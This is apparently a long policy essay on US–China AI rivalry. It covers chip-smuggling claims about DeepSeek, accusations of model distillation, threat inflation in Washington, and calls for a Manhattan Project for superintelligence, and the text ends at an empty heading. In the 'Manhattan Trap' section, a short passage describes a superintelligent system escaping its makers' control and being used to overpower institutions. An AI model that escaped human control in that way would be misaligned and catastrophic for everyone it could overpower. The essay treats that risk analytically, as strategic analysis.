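In January 2025 several people said DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but they disagreed about which models. Heim and Huang mentioned a reported 50,000 H800s. Patel and colleagues estimated about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with the rest mainly H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell to China. They also complained that some people had misreported their estimate as 50,000 H100s. Depending on which version is right, DeepSeek had smuggled none, a fifth or all of its chips.

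In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s bought after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s, but Nvidia had an interest in saying so. That September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s and had used them to prepare experiments. This is weak evidence of a violation, because High-Flyer had invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions.

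DeepSeek's outages in early 2025 are also evidence about its computing capacity, because a company can control what it writes in a technical report more easily than it can hide a failing service. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks when it had to stop accepting new users, but CSIS thinks it far more likely that the company had run out of computing power.

The next accusation came in February 2026, before DeepSeek had said anything. A senior American official told Reuters that the company had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which it could not legally have. The official expected DeepSeek to remove traces of the chips, according to Arab News, and to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's, according to Virginia Business. The Decoder also covered reports that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April.

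The official would not explain how Washington knew, which leaves outsiders little to judge by. The prediction is also hard to disprove, because if DeepSeek credits Huawei, that will look like the expected lie even if it is true. If the official was right, DeepSeek's planned claim would have hidden its use of American chips and exaggerated how good Chinese ones were. A rival that believed the claim would have underestimated how much China still depended on Nvidia.

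### State signal, commercial launch or coincidence

When a launch falls on a politically awkward day, the government may have chosen or approved the date to send a message, the company may have chosen it to get attention, or the date may have had nothing to do with politics.

Launches coincide with political events by chance more often than people expect. Suppose that 15 weeks of the year contain a summit, an official visit or new sanctions. A launch in a random week would then have a 29% chance of coinciding with one. If Chinese companies make 12 major launches a year, three or four will seem well timed, and commentators write about those.

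The evidence that would separate the explanations is mostly inside the company.

| Evidence | State signal | Commercial timing | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release schedule | Officials asked for a date or a change | Managers moved the date to catch the news | The company set the date for other reasons |
| State media | Coverage ready on the day | Coverage follows public interest | Coverage follows public interest |
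| Sales | The company gives some up for a political aim | The company gains | No particular effect |
| Past launches | Cluster around political events | Cluster around trade fairs and competitors' launches | Spread evenly |

It is quite plausible that Huawei deliberately timed the Mate 60 Pro's release to coincide with Raimondo's visit. It put the phone on sale without a launch event, only days after the visit became public. But Apple was about to launch a new iPhone, so Huawei also had a commercial reason to hurry. It could easily have had both motives, and after years of US sanctions it could have wanted to embarrass the official in charge without orders from Beijing.

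The case that Beijing timed R1's release is weaker. DeepSeek had published results from a preview version in November, and the Chinese New Year holiday began eight days after the launch, which gave the company an ordinary reason to finish in January. It also described its methods in enough detail for American companies, which had far more chips, to use them at once. Publishing that detail makes more sense for a young laboratory that wanted a reputation and recruits than for a government trying to frighten a rival. Xi met Liang and other executives on 17 February, four weeks after the launch. The meeting shows that the state was glad to be associated with DeepSeek's success, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

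The commercial explanation fits K3 best. Moonshot released it on its usual six-month schedule and had a stand for it at an AI conference in Shanghai that July. A better sign of state influence is that DeepSeek withheld its new model from Nvidia and AMD before its 2026 release. Chip makers normally get early access so they can make a model run well on their products. An analyst quoted by Virginia Business saw this as part of a probable government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China. DeepSeek could lose users abroad by withholding the model, so it had some reason not to unless Beijing or Huawei offered something in return.

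Knowing who chose the release date would help a rival judge China's intentions, but not whether the product works. Washington could test R1 without knowing why it was released on inauguration day.

### The allegation that Chinese companies copy American models

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of understating how much they rely on American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). American companies use distillation themselves, training smaller models on the answers of their larger ones, but their terms of use forbid competitors to distil their models. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through resold access and shared subscriptions, "likely with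 Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained this way.

There is some independent evidence that DeepSeek trained on answers taken from ChatGPT. Its early models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were, which CSIS considers strong evidence. It is not conclusive, because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote, and a model trained on web pages could pick up the phrase. *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal*, a newsletter item, reports that DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper said any such material had entered its data inadvertently.

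The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is harder to accept. Even 100 billion tokens of American output would be less than 1% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. A small amount of good data can still have a large effect, since DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with only 800,000 examples from R1. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread widely in Chinese industry, but noted that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power.

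The agencies' dates also contain a mistake. They say that DeepSeek drew on American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January of that year. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek updated V3 in March, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the period they gave would still be wrong. The accusation could still be true, but the error gives outsiders, who cannot see the account records behind the accusation, a reason not to rely on its details.

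China replied the next day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless, described distillation as common practice, said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. Much of the statement defends distillation, which would be unnecessary if the companies had never done it. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry instead credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's design.

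Both governments had reasons to distort the truth, since China wants to look self-reliant and American agencies want to protect American companies. The American account can also mislead Americans. On the day of the accusation, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That would follow only if Chinese labs did nothing but copy, but American researchers have reproduced techniques that DeepSeek invented. An official who believed Bessent could miss a real Chinese breakthrough.

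Events in 2027 may show how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies are blocking suspected distillers, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two measures should have different effects. Distillation mainly helps with the later stages of training, so blocking it should first slow the smaller updates between major models. Losing foreign computing power should delay the big training runs for flagship models. If the updates stall while the flagship models arrive on time, the agencies were probably right about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation.

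The first reports suggest that limited computing power is delaying Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, is late, and one source told Reuters that the chip rule could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that its six-month interval between releases could grow to more than a year if it lost all access to computing abroad. Both sources are anonymous, and their companies would like the rule relaxed. A flagship model that arrives on schedule despite such warnings would suggest that the developer had more chips at home than it admitted.

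### What published weights reveal

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models without asking the company. This makes the models' abilities much harder to fake. Foreign testers can choose their own questions, measure the computing each answer takes, and retrain a model to look for abilities that DeepSeek discouraged. They can also count the parameters. V3's weights show that it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which helps explain why it was cheap to train and run.

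A model's weights do not show what data or chips the developer used, how many runs failed, or whether the training data included an American model's answers. The calculation supporting DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours starts from the model's size and assumes that DeepSeek followed the usual rule for how much text to train on. It shows that the figure is plausible, but a developer that had wasted ten times as much computing could have published the same weights.

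Published weights, like any other release, don't show the most a developer can do. Heim and Huang note that Chinese companies shared their progress openly while Anthropic and OpenAI kept some of their best capabilities private, so comparing public models made the American lead look smaller than it was. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its best work, the same comparison would make the American lead look larger than it was. Outsiders might at first mistake the missing release for a delay caused by the chip rule.

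## Is the threat from Chinese AI overstated in American policy debate?

Officials in Washington have to judge Chinese AI from incomplete evidence, and much of what they hear comes from people who want something from them. Some of these people say China is about to overtake the United States, while others say the danger is a sales pitch, and both groups can cite real figures.

### How to tell whether a claim is inflated

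A claim inflates a threat when it goes beyond the evidence available at the time, so a claim can be wrong without being inflated. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany was racing to build one, although Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* still says the scientists were right to press for the project, given how little they knew. Conversely, an official who announces without evidence that a rival has a certain weapon has inflated the threat, even if the rival turns out to have it.

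The first step in checking a claim is to tie it to a measure and a date. "China is ahead" could refer to the best models, computing power, money or the number of firms using AI, and the answer differs for each. The next step is to see whether the claim falls outside the range of estimates that informed people gave at that date. The same method works for claims that understate a threat.

Some claims about Chinese AI can't be checked, either because an official may be relying on secret evidence or because the claim is too vague to be proved wrong. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) argued that the United States risked losing to China, citing a supercomputer modelled on the brain and robots that ran half marathons. Neither is much evidence of who leads in AI, and the article also said that Beijing was not competing to build the best technology.

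An inflated claim does harm only if somebody acts on it, and a government may sensibly ignore it. The political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for an arms build-up that is poorly suited to a state's security environment. A government can make this mistake even when its estimate of the threat is honest.

### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm

Companies that want lighter rules have cited China since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean American companies falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through later campaigns. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's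 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules on training data. The publisher Steve Forbes cited Chinese subsidies and open models to argue for light regulation in *The AI Cold War has begun and America cannot afford to lose*.

Defence companies and the Pentagon benefit from alarm about Chinese AI because it supports larger military budgets. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI services to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over this period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. Politicians benefit because hostility to Beijing is one of the few positions both parties share. Samm Sacks, now at the think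 tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Chip sellers have an interest in saying that China is strong in AI and that export controls are making it stronger. Nvidia calls the controls misguided. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to push China into making its own. Anthropic warns about powerful Chinese AI to argue for tighter controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Both sides of the chip debate therefore have a reason to say that China is close behind.

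Others gain from playing the threat down. Campaigners for strict regulation, or against new data centres, have a stronger case if no rival is about to overtake the United States. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* says mounting evidence seems to show that the threat is "nothing more than a performative manipulation", a stronger claim than any of the figures below support. Beijing also benefits, since Washington would have less reason to restrict chips if it were less worried.

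A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, but they don't determine or reliably predict whether it is true. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND, whose staff and ideas helped shape the Biden administration's controls. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which criticises the thinking behind those controls.

### What the measures show

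The two most common measures are how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones and how much computing power each country has.

The smallest estimates of the American lead over China in AI come from writers who think the United States is running the wrong race. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* both put the lead at two to three months in 2026, down from a year or more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put it at "several months or more" in testimony to a House committee on 16 April (Chan 2026). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in reducing AI risk, gives larger and more precise figures in *China's AI runs on American chips*, as does Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution in his Freedom Frequency essay *America and China*.

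Epoch AI has estimated computing power from customs records and chip production data, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, summarises its estimates. Former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs, and Mint's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* also give figures for computing power.

| Source | Lag of best Chinese models | American computing power as a multiple of China's |
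|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief, April 2026 | 2–3 months | |
| Asia Society, 2026 | 2–3 months | |
| Chan, April 2026 | Several months or more | |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | 6.5 months | About 16 |
| The Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | 6–9 months | About 7 |
| Banyan Hill, from Epoch AI | | More than 7 (new supply, 2022 to June 2026) |
| Foreign Affairs | | About 7 (what each country's firms control) |
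| Mint, January 2026 | | 5 |

Estimates of how many months behind Chinese models are probably differ partly because of timing, since the models look closest just after a launch. The estimates also depend on the tests, because a model can be level on one kind of task and far behind on another. 80,000 Hours' figure is an average over dozens of tests.

The disagreement about computing power is larger, and its causes are harder to see. Some estimates count newly supplied chips, while others count the computing power a country's companies control, wherever it is located. Chips smuggled into China, or rented by Chinese companies in other countries, would be easy to miss in customs data. Still, every estimate puts the United States at least five times ahead. Epoch's figures also show the American share of new supply rising, from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026.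 China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was little more than half as powerful as the world average.

### Five claims and the evidence of their time

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. According to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*, one official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. China did publish a plan that year to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Chan describes it as aimed at using AI in manufacturing, health care and other sectors. Altman's claim was inflated, unless he had evidence that has never been made public.

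In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that in his opinion it was already over. He was well placed to judge how slowly the Pentagon bought software, and his long-range warning was arguable, but his claim that the contest was already over was exaggerated. The year before, OpenAI had released GPT-3, the most discussed language model of the time, and the Bulletin notes that the United States and its partners dominated the chip supply chain, high-impact research and talent.

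Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. If he meant all spending, he was wrong by a wide margin. American private investment in AI alone exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, later planned about $53 billion over three years. If he meant only government money, the claim is more plausible, because Washington budgeted only about $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research in 2025. But outsiders can't see most of what the Chinese military spends, so nobody could have established the threefold figure with confidence. Even an accurate comparison of government spending would have given Congress little idea of which country was investing more in AI.

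Days after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies. His claim about competition matched the evidence, but the release of a good Chinese model could not show what an American regulation had done to American companies. Sacks has also said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that every month therefore counts. His estimate is within the range in the table, but every month counts only if the race has a finish line, and the estimate can't show that it does.

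The fifth claim is about using AI rather than building it. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) said in January that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI at scale. In October the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd went further, saying China was many steps ahead in putting AI into the real economy.

A November 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika summarised in Russian, argues that the United States is better placed than China to put AI to use. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Some 95% of American doctors use electronic records, while many Chinese hospitals, especially rural ones, still keep patients' details on paper. When small hospitals tried to use DeepSeek's models in 2025,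 they lacked systems to collect the data. The press had reported that DeepSeek was spreading rapidly through hospitals, state companies and local governments, but months later analysts found that many were running it on machines unconnected to their other software.

The essay builds on an argument that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made for years. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which change an economy slowly as they spread through many industries. He told The Wire China that leaders fixate on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

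Much of this evidence is indirect, however. Cloud use and electronic records show how ready a country is to use AI, and some of the figures are from 2022 or earlier. China looks stronger in factories, where it accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in one 2024 count, though an industrial robot need not contain much AI. Stimson's claim was defensible because it said "may", but Rudd's version was inflated, at least for offices and hospitals. China aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027, but it is unclear what that number would measure.

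### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The most consequential claim in the American debate is that Beijing is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first and use it to dominate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

Chinese policy documents give some support to the view that the threat is overstated. The AI Plus plan of 2025, the country's most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 only commits the country to exploring paths towards general AI. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and were competing instead to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, and build AI into machines such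 as cars and robots.

A government with a secret superintelligence project would publish the same bland documents, just as the Soviet Union made treaty commitments against germ weapons while secretly developing them. The Chinese state's actions are better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a national project on the American model of AGI would need. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and it could not easily hide diverting a large part of that, because its own companies would run short.

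The evidence from Chinese companies is mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, believe that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

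Observers also disagree about why China concentrates on applications. American Affairs presents the policy as a sincere judgement about where AI's long-term benefits will be. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, points out that betting everything on computing power makes little sense for laboratories that are short of chips. If the policy is a sincere judgement, Chinese leaders may keep to it when they have more chips, but if it is a response to the shortage, they could join the race once the shortage ends.

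The evidence available in 2026 therefore supports the claim that Chinese companies will soon have systems about as capable as today's most advanced American ones, but not the claim that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence. A government could still use such systems for hacking without seeking superintelligence, and Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence.

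### The case that Americans have underrated China

American observers have also often been too relaxed about Chinese AI. The same Bulletin article that warned against an "AI gap" reassured readers that more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there. 80,000 Hours now reports that more and more of the leading researchers who took their first degrees in China are staying in China to work. DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials who had expected export controls to keep China well behind. By June 2026, The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* (2026) said the American lead might be at its smallest in over a year.

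That month Zhipu released a model that reportedly rivalled Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* suggested that the Chinese government might now be able to bypass or disarm many American cyber defences, and added that Zhipu had reportedly trained the model on Chinese chips. The model's performance was a surprise, but finding a flaw is only one step in breaking into a defended network. UnHerd (2026) also pointed out that strong performance on a single benchmark did not put China in the lead, and that Chinese models still lagged in working autonomously.

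Chinese models have also won users abroad, mainly because most of them are free to download. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* says that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% to 30% of global AI use during 2025. The growth is impressive, but calling it a share of global use inflates it, because the data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Most people who use AI never use OpenRouter. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as Doubao, ByteDance's Chinese chatbot, has monthly users.

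Chips are the strongest reason to think today's measures could mislead. Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips took 41% of it in 2025. Factories linked to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers aim to raise output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one to two years. These are plans, and Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. But China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. Dan Wang writes that if China solved its shortage of computing power, it would have almost every other advantage.

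Ben Buchanan, who shaped the Biden administration's AI strategy, and Tantum Collins raised a similar worry in Foreign Affairs in late 2025. They warned that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits, which could erode or even end the country's dominance. Their forecast gives a cause, and it stays within the evidence because it does not claim that China is already ahead.

### How alarm in Washington reaches Beijing

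Chinese officials and researchers read what Americans write about them. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence of an effect on policy, but it shows how a slogan meant for American voters can undermine the Chinese advocates Washington would most like to see succeed.

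Inflated claims can also change what a rival thinks the United States intends. Patell and Guest describe three things an adversary might doubt, and a speech about winning the AI race and dominating the world bears on two of them: whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, and whether Washington would use it against other states. The speaker may only want a larger budget, but a Chinese analyst who can't tell will find it safer to assume the speaker means it, and will expect more harm from letting the United States win.

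Alarm about a Chinese programme can also help to create it. According to Chan, two sets of American measures led China to intensify its chip effort. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. The Biden administration then restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023, partly because some officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Chinese policymakers responded by trying to replace almost the whole supply chain, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

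Some reasons for the controls, such as keeping American chips out of Chinese weapons, did not depend on inflated claims, and Chan credits the controls with slowing Chinese AI in the near term. Since at least 2014, China had wanted to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030, so American pressure probably made an existing programme larger and faster. An official in Washington who sees only the result, a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre, could take it as proof that the early alarm was justified and ask for more controls.

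## How do rivals read calls for a Manhattan Project for advanced AI?

Alarm about China has also led some Americans to call for a government crash programme to build AGI or superintelligence before China does. They compare it with the Manhattan Project, which secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Chinese officials reading such a call must judge whether the programme exists, somebody wants money, or the Americans hope to scare China out of competing.

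### What Americans asked for, and what exists

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He wrote that the owners of superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over everyone else, and he wanted the United States and its allies to get there first.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. Its top recommendation, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, was that Congress "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission also wanted long-term contracts and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to a commenter in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). The commission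 did not say how Congress should invest the money.

President Trump made the same comparison a year later for a different programme, the Genesis Mission. In his executive order of 24 November 2025 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, government data and AI models in one platform for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The Energy Department (2025) said it wanted to double the productivity and impact of American science. The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

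| Call | What it asked for | Public money | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | An American-led effort to reach superintelligence first | None | Private companies' own projects |
| The commission, November 2024 | A programme to reach AGI first | No known funding by Congress | No publicly known programme |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | An AI platform for science | Whatever Congress provides | An Energy Department programme, with a first demonstration due by August 2026 |

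Companies are doing the work closest to what Aschenbrenner and the commission wanted, mostly with private money, which far exceeds the Pentagon's awards to AI developers.

A foreign reader could easily confuse the Genesis Mission with the commission's proposal. Both are modeled on the Manhattan Project, they came a year apart, and Trump's order opens by describing a race for "global technology dominance". The Energy Department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and the order includes national security sites in the project. A suspicious analyst might take the platform for a cover for a secret program, as Biopreparat's drug factories were.

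### Announcement, sales pitch or threat

A public call is weak evidence that a secret programme already exists, since nobody needs to ask Congress for something the government is already doing. Moscow learned about the original Manhattan Project from spies rather than from public calls, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. But a call does show that influential people want a programme, and a government considering a preventive strike cares about what its rival will have in a few years.

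Some people who call for a Manhattan Project may mainly want money. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. In 2017, Sam Altman asked for government money while claiming that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". A Chinese analyst who knows this history could reasonably discount the commission's proposal, but would be wrong if Congress then funded it.

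A government might also make the call to convince China that it cannot win and should come to terms. That works only if losing the race looks tolerable, and people who call for the programme usually insist that it would not be. Talk of "complete dominance" raises the harm a rival expects from doing nothing, which moves it closer to the strike threshold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He was writing for Americans, but the comparison is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

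American politicians also disagree. In November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. The same month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on superintelligence and an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Rivals have to guess whose view will decide policy and for how long.

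### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who believes the case for a race should also expect the race to be disastrous. They assume that a rival shares two beliefs a supporter of the race must hold, and work out what that rival would do. They do not try to prove that superintelligence is possible.

Calls for a Manhattan Project for advanced AI rest on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or interfere. The system must also be able to stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating. The second belief is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If the Chinese government did not understand it, China would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason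 to hurry.

China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could steal the research, which would shrink or erase the American lead. If it could not, it would have more reason to sabotage or attack the project. Katzke and Futerman think a limited strike on data centres and chip factories might look less dangerous to Beijing than waiting. They cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war.

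The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, and they find a problem with each:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the argument for an American race fails.
- The United States might hide how far it has got. They consider this unlikely, because China could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers, and might have spies inside.
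- China might think it has a good chance of winning. This requires a close race, in which neither side can afford to slow down for safety.

A race could end badly even without a war. A system that can overpower every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress that produces a decisive advantage also leaves little time to learn how to control it. If its makers kept control, the few people who command the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign ones, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

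### Would each side race anyway?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Katzke and Futerman think the race for superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The table uses their numbers and lists the American result first.

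| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table has the 0s and 2s the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case. The version here follows their explanation.)

If q is the probability that China holds back, these numbers make holding back worth 10q to the United States and racing worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that is 9 instead of 2, the United States needs to be more than 50% sure that China will hold back. If it is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better for the United States even if China is certain to hold back.

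A call for a Manhattan Project can do harm even if nobody funds the project, because it lowers a rival's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. China's estimate could fall from 60% to 40% without changing its decision if winning alone is worth 2, but the same fall would start a race if winning alone is worth 9.

People who favour a race usually argue that it is already under way, or soon will be, and that hoping for cooperation is naive. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how a careful government could agree with them. Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. But the example leaves out war. If the American project also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of going ahead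 would be 23.5%, and Washington would do better to hold back. The disagreement is therefore largely about probabilities that nobody can measure.

Chinese policy documents and the state's use of its computing power do not suggest a national race for superintelligence. This weakens the claim that the United States has no choice but to race. It also makes a Chinese strike less likely, because leaders who don't expect AI to give any country a decisive advantage have little reason to risk a war to stop a rival from gaining one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. If he is right, China has less reason to attack but also less reason to accept limits.

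*The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who promise dominance. Someone who wants more AI research for gradual economic growth doesn't have to hold either of the two beliefs, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their case for cooperation also assumes that outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which is harder to believe when the same companies may be doing both in the same data centres.

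### How Chinese commentators read American proposals

Chinese commentators have also been suspicious of American proposals to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow their progress so that safety work could keep up, and Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, asked several Chinese experts about this, and the Russian state media outlet Sputnik reprinted their answers in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

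Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought the companies were excusing investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, said Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. The article concluded that American officials who rejected a pause and executives who wanted a slowdown were both trying to contain China.

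This reading has some basis. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to tighten chip controls and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its edge over China. But someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI might also want to keep chips from a rival that had not agreed to slow down. Amodei called that possibility his "toughest dilemma".

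Chinese commentators have also overstated China's position. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month. The two presidents had agreed to the talks in May, before those partnerships were formed. A *Global Times* article cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure leaves out computing power, in which the United States is far ahead.

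Other Chinese scholars are more hopeful. In a commentary on the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that the governments discuss chip exports separately, to improve the atmosphere.

### What Chinese officials say, and what they may think

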